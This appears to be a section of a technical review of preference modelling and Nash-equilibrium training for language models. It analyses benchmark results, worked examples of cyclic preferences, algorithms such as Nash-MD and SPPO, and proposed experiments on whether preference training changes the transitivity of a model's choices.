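*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports a large gain on this benchmark for the smaller of two base models. Both kinds of preference model were trained on about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork. Starting from Gemma-2B-it, the Bradley-Terry model scored 74.85 and the best General Preference Model, with six coordinates, scored 82.29. Starting from the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were 90.56 and 91.90.

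Most of the gain for the smaller model disappeared when the developers of the hybrid retrained both models. The two-coordinate General Preference Model's score barely changed, from 80.33 to 80.99, but the Bradley-Terry score rose from 74.85 to 79.76, which cut the difference from 5.5 points to 1.2. One possible reason is that the new baseline divided score differences by 0.1 during training, a setting the earlier paper lists only for the vector model. With Llama, the difference was 0.8 points originally and 0.7 after retraining, so a small advantage on this benchmark seems to replicate.

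*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. In five of its six categories, a model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

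*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* gives these results for models trained on the Skywork pairs:

| Model | Gemma-2B-it: average | Ties | Llama-3.1-8B: average | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 37.25 | 70.10 | 73.53 |
| General Preference, 2 coordinates | 55.32 | 38.24 | 70.08 | 71.57 |
| General Preference, 4 coordinates | 56.40 | 37.25 | 69.69 | 73.53 |
| Hybrid, score + 2 coordinates | 57.63 | 39.22 | 70.95 | 74.51 |
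| Hybrid, score + 4 coordinates | 57.12 | 39.22 | 70.67 | 74.51 |

With Gemma-2B-it, the best hybrid scores 1.23 points higher than the best General Preference Model, which is the paper's headline gain. The hybrid leads Bradley-Terry by 1.70 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. The General Preference Model on its own does slightly better than Bradley-Terry in only one of the four comparisons.

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Given the number of prompts in each category, one model's average has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Testing the models on the same prompts cancels some of this error, but the paper reports only one score for each configuration, so the variation between training runs is unknown. In the paper's ablations, removing one feature at a time changed the average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points. Three of the twelve reduced versions beat the full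 model, and one of them has the highest Llama score in the paper, 71.25.

The paper emphasises its results on Ties, which it says confirm the value of combining scores with a cyclic part. But Ties has only 102 prompts, and every figure in the table is a whole number of prompts divided by 102. With Gemma, the hybrid got 40 right, compared with 38 for Bradley-Terry and 39 for the better General Preference Model. With Llama, it got 76, compared with 75 for each of its closest rivals. The whole numbers also suggest that the researchers counted prompts instead of using the benchmark's weighted score, which accounts for the size of the gaps between answers.

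### Do the gains come from cycles?

Even if the gains are real, neither benchmark requires a model to represent a cycle. A reward model could answer every question correctly by scoring good responses higher than bad ones and, in Ties, by giving all the correct answers the same score. With Gemma, the hybrid's gains over the best General Preference Model came mostly from detecting factual errors (4.4 points) and recognising answers that stay on topic (3.4 points). These questions have right answers, so circular preferences are unlikely there.

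Cycles could still matter indirectly if the training labels contain them, because the cyclic part of a model could fit them and leave the scalar part to learn a cleaner ranking. Neither paper reports how many cycles the Skywork pairs contain or how often the trained models predict a cycle among real responses.

The hybrid's cyclic part doesn't isolate cycles either. It would be purely cyclic, in the theorem's sense, if its vectors averaged zero, but in the two-coordinate version trained from Gemma they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). The paper acknowledges that this part may therefore carry some of the ranking.

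Extra capacity may also explain some of the gains, though probably not through the added parameters, since a few more outputs add little to a two-billion-parameter network. The larger change is in which functions the model can learn. A vector model can fit uneven margins that Bradley-Terry can't, as in the chess example, and fixing the vectors' length limits how extreme its predictions become. Either could improve accuracy on transitive data. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the two-coordinate hybrid scored higher than the more flexible four-coordinate model. The hybrid's built-in scalar may make an ordinary ranking easier to learn.

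A later paper, *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), uses a six-coordinate version of the General Preference Model to train a policy. It describes the coordinates in terms of qualities rather than cycles, with three pairs that roughly contrast helpfulness with verbosity, factual accuracy with fluency, and safety with directness. A weighted sum of such qualities would still be a single score, so a vector model gains something only if the qualities combine in a more complicated way, which may or may not involve cycles.

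Better training data has a much larger effect than either design. In the comparison by Malik and colleagues, the top model was the Llama 3.1 8B version of Skywork's Bradley-Terry models, which was trained on 26 million pairs and averaged 84.1. The best hybrid of the same size, trained on about 80,000 pairs, averaged 13 points lower.

A fairer test of whether cycles matter would keep the two-coordinate General Preference Model but confine its vectors to less than half a circle. The restricted model could still fit uneven margins but could not predict a cycle. Researchers could compare the restricted and unrestricted models on new human judgments of all three pairs in each triple. If the unrestricted model predicted those judgments better, and its advantage came from triples where it predicted a cycle, that would be good evidence that it had learned real cycles from the feedback.

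## Training experiments: Nash equilibrium methods in place of reward maximisation

If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no answer is best and there is no score to maximise. A preference model can represent this cycle, but that doesn't settle what a policy trained on the model should do. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains towards a policy that no other policy beats on average.

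### The game between two policies

Two policies answer the same prompt, and each earns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer to the other's. If $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and an answer has a win rate of one half against itself, the first policy's expected win rate is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y,z} \pi(y)\,\pi'(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

NLHF looks for the policy with the best worst case:

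$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This policy wins at least half the time against any rival. Let $v$ be the win rate it can guarantee. The two players' win rates add up to one, so the policy also holds every opponent to at most $1-v$, and no policy can hold its opponents lower. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that, when players may randomise, the most one player can guarantee equals the lowest limit the other can impose. So $v = 1-v$, and $v$ is one half. If both players use $\pi^*$, neither can gain by switching, so the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium.

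Voting theorists knew this solution long before language models as a maximal lottery, a random draw among candidates that no other draw beats. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) trace it to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, and to a 2015 paper by Dudík and co-authors, who call it the von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues also point out that if data from two populations lead to the same solution, merging the data doesn't change it, which is useful to developers who reuse preference datasets.

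### Solving the worked example

In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The equilibrium policy gives answer A 25% of the time, B 25% and C 50%. When three answers form a cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. C has the largest probability because the majority preferring A to B is 20 points above an even split, while the other two majorities are each 10 points above.

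Training on the fitted scores gives a different result, because A has the highest score. The table shows how often three simple rivals beat each policy. Each policy starts from a reference policy that gives every answer the same probability.

| Rival | Reward maximisation, no KL penalty (always A) | Reward maximisation, $\beta = 0.1$ | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 49% | 50% |
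| Always B | 30% | 37% | 50% |
| Always C | 60% | 57% | 50% |

Duplicates of an answer could reverse the order of the fitted scores, but they don't change the equilibrium probabilities of the other answers. If the dataset contains three equally good versions of C, they share its 50%, and A and B keep 25% each. In the earlier example of five people ranking colours, the fitted scores favoured red, but the equilibrium puts all its probability on blue, the Condorcet winner.

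Halpern and colleagues write that Nash learning has optimal welfare guarantees. Such guarantees limit how much average satisfaction a method can lose because it learns which answer people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

### When the equilibrium mixes answers

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if no pair of answers is tied, the equilibrium mixes answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that it then mixes at least three. A Condorcet winner beats any policy that sometimes gives a different answer, so only a policy that always gives the winner can be an equilibrium. Without a Condorcet winner, every answer loses to some other answer, so no policy that always gives the same answer can be an equilibrium. A mixture of just two answers also fails, because one of them beats the other, and always giving that one beats the mixture.

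One argument for training towards a Nash equilibrium is that it preserves minority preferences, whereas a policy trained to maximise reward tends to collapse to one answer. But the equilibrium preserves them only when majority preferences form a cycle. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the equilibrium policy gives that answer every time, whatever the other 49% prefer.

This also weakens one of the arguments Swamy et al. make against reward models. They imagine two options that each appeal to half the population. A small sampling error gives one option a slightly higher reward, and the trained policy then chooses it almost exclusively. A Nash policy would do the same, because with only two options, an estimate that 51% of people prefer one makes it the Condorcet winner.

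Even in a cycle, the mixture doesn't match the sizes of the groups. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives the equilibrium for three groups with the same rankings as in the birthday example. If 40% of annotators mainly want plain speaking, 35% substance and 25% kindness, the policy answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, so B appears less often than C even though more annotators rank it first.

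### Nash-MD step by step

A language model has too many possible answers for the game to be solved directly, so training has to approach the equilibrium gradually. The obvious method is self-play, which compares answers from the current policy with each other and shifts the policy towards the winners. In the worked example, a policy that starts with equal probabilities first shifts towards A, which has the highest average win rate. As A becomes common, C starts to win more, then B, then A again. The latest policy may keep circling the equilibrium. The average of all the policies does approach it, but storing and averaging many copies of a large model is impractical.

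Munos and co-authors' algorithm, Nash-MD, changes the opponent. (MD stands for mirror descent, the optimisation method it adapts.) It adds a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ to the game, and each round has three steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy to make an opponent, $\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
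2. Find each answer's win rate against that opponent, $P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)$.
3. Raise the probability of answers that win and lower that of answers that lose: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}$.

The pull towards the reference policy damps the circling. Munos et al. prove that, with suitable step sizes, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. After $T$ rounds, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. This bound is weak when $\beta$ is small. At 0.008, the value used in their experiments, it falls below 1 only after about 125,000 rounds.

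The version for language models is an approximation. It samples one answer from the policy and another from the blended opponent, compares them with the preference model, and uses the result in an ordinary reinforcement learning update. A separate mixing weight sets how much of the reference policy goes into the opponent. At 0 the method is self-play, and at 1 the policy trains only against the reference policy.

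### Later methods

#### Self-play

Swamy and co-authors prove that one policy can play both sides of the game. If both players start identical and learn by the same rule, they get the same feedback because the game is symmetric, so they make the same update and stay identical. The paper's method, SPO, samples several answers from one policy, compares every pair, and uses each answer's share of wins as its reward.

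The SPO experiments also included one of the few tests on preferences known to be cyclic, built by combining subpopulations. In a simulated control task, training with a reward model always ended in a single fixed behaviour, while SPO consistently found the equilibrium. This result confirms the theory in a small setting, but the task did not involve language.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* adapts the idea to language models. In each round of its method, SPPO, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, a preference model estimates each answer's win rate against the current policy, and training minimises

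$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2$$

SPPO gives each answer its own target for the change in log probability, equal to $\eta$ times the answer's win rate against the policy minus one half, which is the policy's average win rate against itself. An answer that wins 70% of the time should therefore gain $0.2\eta$ in log probability, and one that wins 30% should lose the same amount. DPO only widens the gap between a chosen and a rejected answer, so the chosen one can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. A successor to SPPO, *S-SPPO* (2026), adjusts the preference margin according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing answers are.

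#### Direct losses on pairs

Other methods use a loss on pairs of answers, so the normalising term cancels, as it does in DPO. In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) train the policy to predict the difference in reward between two answers. They say the method extends to intransitive preferences, with win rates replacing rewards. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) also uses a loss on pairs. Online IPO repeatedly applies the IPO loss to pairs of answers that the current policy has just generated, which amounts to self-play in the preference game.

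According to the SPPO paper, the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) used the ordinary DPO loss, and the researchers built the training pairs from numerical scores that GPT-4 gave each response. Pairs built from such scores can't form a cycle within a prompt, so those experiments didn't test what happens when preferences are cyclic.

#### Faster convergence without the penalty

The KL penalty makes the game easier to solve but changes its solution. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights update, an algorithm that doesn't use the penalty. It damps the circling by anticipating the opponent's play. In each round, the policy takes a provisional step, assuming its opponent will play as it did in the previous round, then updates using the win rates against the provisional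 policy.

The gap $\delta$ measures the distance from equilibrium and is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate exceeds one half. SPPO needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ rounds to reach a gap of $\delta$, and the best earlier methods need on the order of $1/\delta$. The optimistic method needs on the order of $\log(1/\delta)$, after an initial period that depends on the game. For a gap of 0.01, these expressions come to 10,000, 100 and about 5, ignoring constants that may be large.

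The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. That assumption fails whenever a Condorcet winner exists or one answer loses to all the others. Since a language model can write nonsense, the assumption doesn't hold for real prompts unless someone first restricts the answers to a short list of serious candidates.

#### Solving the game at inference time

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) applies Nash equilibrium methods without changing the model's weights. Its Best-of-Nash method draws $N$ answers from the model, has a preference model compare every pair, computes the equilibrium among those answers, and samples from it. With 64 answers, this takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt. A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the exact calculation with faster repeated updates.

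They tested both methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared every output with a reference answer, in both orders. Best-of-Nash raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. The summary result roughly matched that of a version of the model trained with DPO. These gains include the benefit of choosing among 64 attempts, so they don't show how much the equilibrium calculation adds.

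The theoretical guarantee is of little use for long answers. It limits the gap to three times the preference model's error multiplied by a coverage term, which by its definition equals one divided by the probability of the least likely answer. For a language model, that term is extremely large, while the gap can never exceed 1.

### Do Nash-trained policies give better answers?

#### Summaries of Reddit posts

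Munos and his co-authors compared NLHF with standard RLHF on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They trained a preference model and a reward model of the same size on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model agreed with held-out human labels about 78% of the time, and the reward model about 76%. All policies started from the same supervised model and trained for 10,000 steps.

PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged the summaries in place of humans. The table shows how often each policy's summaries beat those of the RLHF policy, according to PaLM 2 and to the preference model used in training. The preference model's figures include an adjustment for the KL penalty, so the two columns don't measure quite the same thing.

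| Policy | Mixing weight | PaLM 2 | Training preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 48.9% | 74.1% |
| Nash-MD | 0.125 | 59.8% | 76.9% |
| Nash-MD | 0.25 | 51.9% | 75.2% |
| Nash-MD | 0.375 | 56.1% | 74.4% |
| Best response to the reference policy | 1 | 14.8% | 16.7% |

The best Nash-MD policy clearly beat RLHF with PaLM 2 as the judge. However, results for neighbouring mixing weights jump from 59.8% to 51.9% and back to 56.1%, while the sampling error is at most 2.3 points. Some of this spread is probably variation between training runs, so picking the best of several runs exaggerates the advantage. Self-play led under the preference model used in training, but that lead disappeared with PaLM 2. This suggests that some policies had learned to score well on the preference model in ways that didn't carry over to another judge.

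The PaLM 2 results contain a cycle among three policies. RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat a policy averaged over training 51.2% of the time, and the averaged policy beat RLHF 51.0% of the time. All three margins are within the sampling error, so the cycle is probably noise.

Munos and his co-authors say they didn't set out to show that either method is better. They note that the comparison also depends on the quality of the two fitted models, and the preference model was slightly more accurate.

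#### SPPO on general instructions

SPPO used 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and took its preferences from PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. SPPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.53% starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and 38.77% starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper puts the improvement at more than 11 points. It also reports that SPPO beat repeated rounds of DPO and IPO on other benchmarks, where those methods tended to get worse as they optimised for PairRM's preferences.

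The paper gives the intransitivity of human preferences as a reason for the method, but the gains could have other causes. Unlike DPO, SPPO gives each answer its own target, which could help even if PairRM's preferences were transitive.

#### The hybrid model with a changing game

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* provides a better-controlled comparison, because it runs the same SPPO algorithm with different preference models. It also introduces DSPPO, a variant that changes the balance between the hybrid model's scalar and cyclic parts from round to round. In round $t$, the preference score is

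$$s_t = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t}}\right)s_{\text{scalar}} + \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t}}\right)s_{\text{cyclic}}$$

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts judged by GPT-4 Turbo, policies trained with the preference models built on Gemma-2B-it had these win rates after the third round:

| Preference model and algorithm | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with SPPO | 40.9% |
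| General Preference Model with SPPO | 42.1% |
| Hybrid with DSPPO | 46.8% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, the hybrid with DSPPO peaked at 44.75%, 1.75 points higher than the hybrid with ordinary SPPO.

The schedule makes it hard to credit these results to cycles. The experiments set $\lambda$ to 1, so the cyclic part had no weight in the first round, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third, while the scalar part had 200%, 171% and 158%. The most successful policy therefore learned from a signal more transitive than the hybrid model's own predictions, and it did better than the policy trained on those predictions unchanged.

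Bradley-Terry scores, which cannot represent cycles, also account for about three quarters of the total gain in a test with a larger policy, Gemma-2-9B-it. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 38.38% before training, 48.79% after SPPO with Bradley-Terry scores, and 52.20% at its peak with the hybrid and DSPPO.

All of these win rates come from AI judges. The paper on the hybrid compared GPT verdicts with human ones and considered them reliable. But agreement with people on typical pairs of responses doesn't show that a judge reproduces the disagreements between groups that cause Condorcet cycles. If people's majority preferences form a cycle but the judge has one consistent ranking, the win rates measure how well a policy matches that ranking and don't capture the main advantage claimed for the equilibrium.

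### Objections to the equilibrium

#### The penalty changes the solution

A policy at the equilibrium of the penalised game can still lose to a rival in the original game. Suppose the reference policy in the worked example answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalised equilibrium answers A about 75% of the time, B 3% and C 22%, and a rival that always answers C beats it 57% of the time. This result is no better than that of the reward-trained policy in the earlier table, which started from equal probabilities.

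One remedy is to use a smaller penalty. At 0.008, the same rival would win less than 51% of the time. Another is to drop the penalty, as Chen and his co-authors do. But Munos and his co-authors include it partly because a preference model is most accurate on answers like those it was trained on. Without a penalty, the policy can drift towards unusual answers that the preference model rates too highly.

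#### One user gets one random answer

Pásztor and his co-authors object that randomness is undesirable when an application needs consistent answers. The birthday equilibrium picks one of the three answers at random, so each user has a one-third chance of getting the answer they like best. A policy that always answers A also satisfies a third of users, but they are the same users every time. Swamy and his co-authors see the benefit of randomising as leaving no large group consistently unhappy.

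Neither policy does as well as one that infers from the conversation whether the user wants plain speaking, substance or kindness. Such a policy could give everyone their first choice, and there would be no cycle within any group. The equilibrium is a compromise for when the model can't infer what the user wants.

#### Small errors can change which answer wins

The exact equilibrium is Smith consistent, meaning it only uses answers from the Smith set, the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group. A policy that sometimes gave an answer from outside this set would lose to the same policy with those answers removed. Liu, Long and their co-authors have since studied whether game-based methods keep this property when the preference rates contain noise.

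It can fail even with only two answers. Suppose 51% of people prefer the first, and the preference model estimates 49%. The Smith set contains only the first answer, but the trained policy always gives the second.

The damage is limited if measured by win rates instead. If every estimated rate is within two percentage points of the truth, no rival can beat the resulting policy more than 52% of the time, because the estimates have the policy tying or beating every rival. Reward maximisation has no such guarantee when preferences are cyclic. In the worked example, it produces a policy that loses to C 60% of the time, even when all three rates are known exactly.

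### Rival solutions

#### Stackelberg learning

Pásztor and his co-authors let the players move in turn. A leader answers the prompt, and a follower sees that answer and tries to write one that people would prefer. The leader's best choice is therefore the answer whose lowest win rate is highest. In the worked example, A's lowest win rate is 40% (against C), B's is 30% (against A), and C's is 40% (against B), so the leader can choose either A or C and does not need to randomise.

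The follower is useful when a user asks for another attempt. In the birthday example, it replaces A with C, C with B and B with A. A user who wants A gets it within two attempts 67% of the time and always within three. With independent draws from the Nash equilibrium, the chances are 56% within two attempts and 70% within three.

The main experiment used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on HelpSteer2. The leader and a Nash-MD policy each beat a standard RLHF policy about 61% of the time, and were almost exactly even against each other. The follower's revisions beat the Nash-MD policy's answers 59% of the time. The preference model judged these comparisons, so the results measure how well each method optimised its target, not what people would think of the answers. The follower also had the advantage of seeing a first draft. But the Nash-MD policy's answers did not improve when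 it was asked to revise them, so training specifically for revision does seem to matter.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model and compared it with a DPO model trained from the same starting point on the same prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate was 35.0% for the leader, 44.6% for the follower and 33.4% for DPO. Without the adjustment for length, DPO had the highest win rate at 40.2%, compared with 25.6% for the leader and 34.5% for the follower. The follower was also worse than its starting model at following precise instructions.

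#### A Markov chain of revisions

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, find the Nash approach too pessimistic, since it prepares a policy for the worst possible opponent. They propose repeated revision instead. Given a current answer $x$, the next answer is $y$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{U(x,y)}$$

where $U(x,y)$ is large when people prefer $y$ to $x$. The share of time that the process spends on each answer settles down, and those shares define the trained policy.

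They prove that when preferences are close to a difference of scores, the chain and the Nash equilibrium agree to a first approximation, and both are close to a reward-trained policy. The first step of either method approximately reproduces reward training, and the cyclic part of the preferences enters from the second step onwards. This is visible even in the worked example, whose cycle isn't especially weak. Taking log odds for $U$, and with a reference policy that gives each answer the same probability, the results for A, B and C are:

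| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training on average log odds | 38% | 29% | 33% |
| Nash equilibrium | 37% | 28% | 35% |
| Markov chain | 37% | 29% | 34% |

The methods give different results only when the reference policy has less influence. As that influence disappears, reward maximisation always answers A, the Nash equilibrium gives C about half the time, and the chain gives each answer a third of the time as it cycles from A to C to B and back to A. A developer who uses a strong KL penalty may therefore see little difference between reward training and Nash training, even on cyclic preferences.

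### The cycle stays in the preference model

In all the methods that train a policy on a preference model, the preference model represents the cycle, while the policy is a single probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The Nash policy for the worked example gives C twice the probability of A or B, but these probabilities aren't enough to work out that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Other cyclic preferences, with larger or smaller margins in the same proportions, lead to the same policy.

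Nash training therefore needn't make a model's elicited choices more cyclic than reward training would. Reward maximisation can produce cyclic choices, as in the three comparison questions about the birthday answers. Without a KL penalty, Nash training would produce the same cyclic choices, because when only two replies are possible, the one that most people agree with is a Condorcet winner.

The two methods could still differ if training on ordinary prompts affects how a model later compares answers, as the reuse hypothesis supposes. The policies trained with Bradley-Terry scores, the General Preference Model and the hybrid would suit a test of this, since they share a starting model and, in the SPPO runs, a training algorithm. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compares the quality of their answers. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to ask each policy to choose between pairs of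 options and count the stable cycles in its choices.

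## Before-and-after comparisons: what preference training does to transitivity

Nobody appears to have trained copies of one model on the same cyclic feedback, some with a scalar reward and some without, and then counted the cycles in their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly reports that no study has applied GARP or SARP to Nash-trained policies. Economists use these two conditions to check whether choices made at different prices and budgets could come from maximising one utility function. The available evidence comes from studies that make only part of the comparison.

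### The experiment the question needs

The experiment would start from one base model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate good answers. Researchers would collect human judgments on all three pairs in many sets of three answers and keep the sets whose majority preferences form a cycle. If they found too few, they could build cycles from ratings, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* did, although people might not actually hold those preferences.

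They would then train three copies of the model on identical data, one with DPO, one with a reward model and one with a Nash method. A fourth copy would get only further SFT on the chosen answers, to show what extra training does without comparisons. A fifth would be trained with DPO on sets of answers with equally large majorities but no cycles.

The researchers would use ordinary prompts for training and only afterwards ask each copy of the model to choose between pairs of answers, in both orders and in several wordings. They would keep these comparison questions out of training because training on them could teach the model a preference cycle even with a scalar reward.

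The majorities in each cycle should be unequal, as in the worked example where the fitted scores give the order A, C, B. The main explanations then predict different choices:

| Explanation | After training on scores | After Nash training |
|---|---|---|
| The model reuses the fitted scores | A over C, C over B | More cycles |
| The model learns what most people prefer | The majority cycle | The majority cycle |
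| Its choices come from pretraining | Same as before | Same as before |

Detecting a fall in the share of cyclic sets from 20% to 10% would take about 200 sets for each copy. The researchers should also sample the model's answers instead of relying on first-word probabilities. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), which follows models' choices of brands through training, compared the two methods. The methods agreed within a few percentage points in every case except OLMo 3 7B after DPO, where they gave 36% and 51%. Preference training may therefore change how well a first-word probability reflects the model's answer.

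### DPO and Nash training on the same rankings

Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) come closest to this design in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*. They trained three base models, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Nemo, with both DPO and Nash-MD. The feedback came from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which about 17 people on average rank four answers to each prompt. They trained a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each set of rankings that should, in theory, noticeably change the model, for a total of 520 DPO runs and 715 Nash-MD runs.

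They measured the probability of each of the four answers. Because probabilities always rank the answers, this measurement can't reveal a cycle in the model's choices. But the results show what could go wrong in an experiment that looks for one.

DPO came very close to its theoretical optimum, even where that optimum is counterintuitive. At the optimum, adding an annotator who ranks an answer first can lower that answer's probability, and adding one who ranks it last can raise it. The trained models reproduced 65 of the 67 such effects that theory predicted.

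Nash-MD was less reliable. In some cases, the equilibrium gives nearly all the probability to an answer the base model almost never writes, but training favoured another answer that was more likely to begin with. Holliday and colleagues could not fix this by changing the training settings. Incomplete training could therefore explain a difference in how often a Nash-trained model's and a DPO-trained model's choices form cycles, so researchers would first have to check that the Nash policy had reached its equilibrium.

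When a model trains on two sets of rankings in sequence, their order also affects the optimum under Nash learning, but not under DPO. In one CoVal example, the two orders lead to Nash policies that put nearly all their probability on different answers.

The proof of this uses the same three rankings as the birthday example. DPO on those rankings leaves every policy unchanged because the fitted scores are equal. Nash training changes every policy except one that already gives the three answers equal probability. An experiment with a symmetric cycle would therefore compare a model that had hardly changed with one that had changed a lot. Unequal majorities reduce this problem, and researchers could also compare copies at a similar KL divergence from the starting model.

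### Open checkpoints

The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints of its OLMo 3 models after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so anyone could count preference cycles at each stage. The counts would provide little evidence about cyclic human feedback, though, because people did not label the DPO data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), that data consists of 125,000 pairs from a simple heuristic, 125,000 that GPT-4.1 judged, and 10,000 from synthetic multi-turn conversations.

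The heuristic always prefers an answer from Qwen 3 32B to one from a much smaller model. Pukdee and co-authors' result on pairs from two fixed sources therefore implies that about half of the data contains no population-level cycles. OLMo 3 could show whether ordinary DPO changes how often a model's choices form cycles, but not whether DPO removes cycles that were in the feedback.

Several studies have followed other kinds of preference through these checkpoints. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct's preference for harmless options did not increase from the base model through SFT, then rose sharply at DPO. The Think version, which writes out its reasoning, went through the same stages but never acquired the preference. Its DPO pairs contrast strong and weak reasoning, whereas the Instruct pairs compare chat responses. So DPO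 can change what a model chooses, but the effect depends on what the pairs compare. A finding about cycles in one version therefore might not hold for the other.

The brand study roughly tests whether scores for written answers carry over to choices. In half of the pairs, Qwen's answer always wins, so a model that reused the scores might come to favour Qwen's brands. After DPO, the two OLMo pipelines' preference for those brands had changed by −4 and +3 percentage points, neither distinguishable from zero. This is only weak evidence against reuse, because the brand named in an answer is a small part of the difference between a strong model's answers and a weak one's.

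*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a prospect theory model to choices between risky prospects and found that neither DPO nor the later reinforcement learning systematically changed the fitted parameters. Stable parameters don't show whether the number of cycles changed, because a prospect theory model values each prospect separately and so cannot represent a cycle.

The same difficulty affects decisiveness, which Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* to check for damage from fine-tuning. They asked models to choose between two items at a time from a set of 500, fitted a utility to each item, and calculated how far the predicted choices were from even odds. Qwen3-14B's decisiveness fell from 65.3 to an average of 33.4 when it was trained on synthetic documents after its post-training. But a model that always chose A over B, B over C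 and C over A would score zero on those three items, as would a model that chose at random.

### Llama models before and after chat training

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested transitivity directly by comparing base and chat versions of Llama 2 at three sizes and Llama 3 at two, ten models in all. (Meta calls the Llama 3 chat versions "Instruct".) The models chose between gambles from experiments on people. Three sets of five gambles came from Tversky's 1969 study and two sets came from a 2014 study. A typical question offered a 7/24 chance of winning 5.00 or an 8/24 chance of winning 4.75.

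The questions came in six formats, with chances written as fractions or percentages and prizes written as plain numbers, with the word "dollars", or with a dollar sign. Each model answered every question in both orders with ten random seeds, which made 60,000 choices. Song and colleagues then pooled the two orders to get 20 choices for each pair.

For every combination of model, gamble set and format, they calculated two Bayes factors, 600 in total. One compared weak stochastic transitivity with a model that allows any pattern of choices, and the other compared a mixture of consistent rankings with that same model. They treated a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity and one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it.

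Only 11 of the 600 were substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Eight involved percentages, and six of those also had a dollar sign. Song and his co-authors suggest that fine-tuning may have made the models' answers more variable.

These failures are weaker evidence than they seem against the argument that preference training installs transitivity. Ten of the 11 were failures of the mixture model, which a chooser can fail without having any majority cycle. Only one of the 300 tests of weak transitivity gave substantial evidence against it.

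The base models' perfect record is also easy to explain without consistent preferences. A model that chooses at random satisfies both conditions, since every choice rate is 50%. So does one that always answers "Gamble 1", because pooling the two orders gives each gamble in a pair exactly 10 choices out of 20. Only about 5% of all possible combinations of choice rates satisfy the mixture model, so the highest possible Bayes factor in its favour is about 20. The model that always answers "Gamble 1" would get about 19, but on weak transitivity it would get exactly 1, which is inconclusive.

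Song et al. report that the mixture model consistently fitted the base models best, which is what we would expect if those models behaved this way. Chat training may simply have made some models' choices decisive enough to fail the test.
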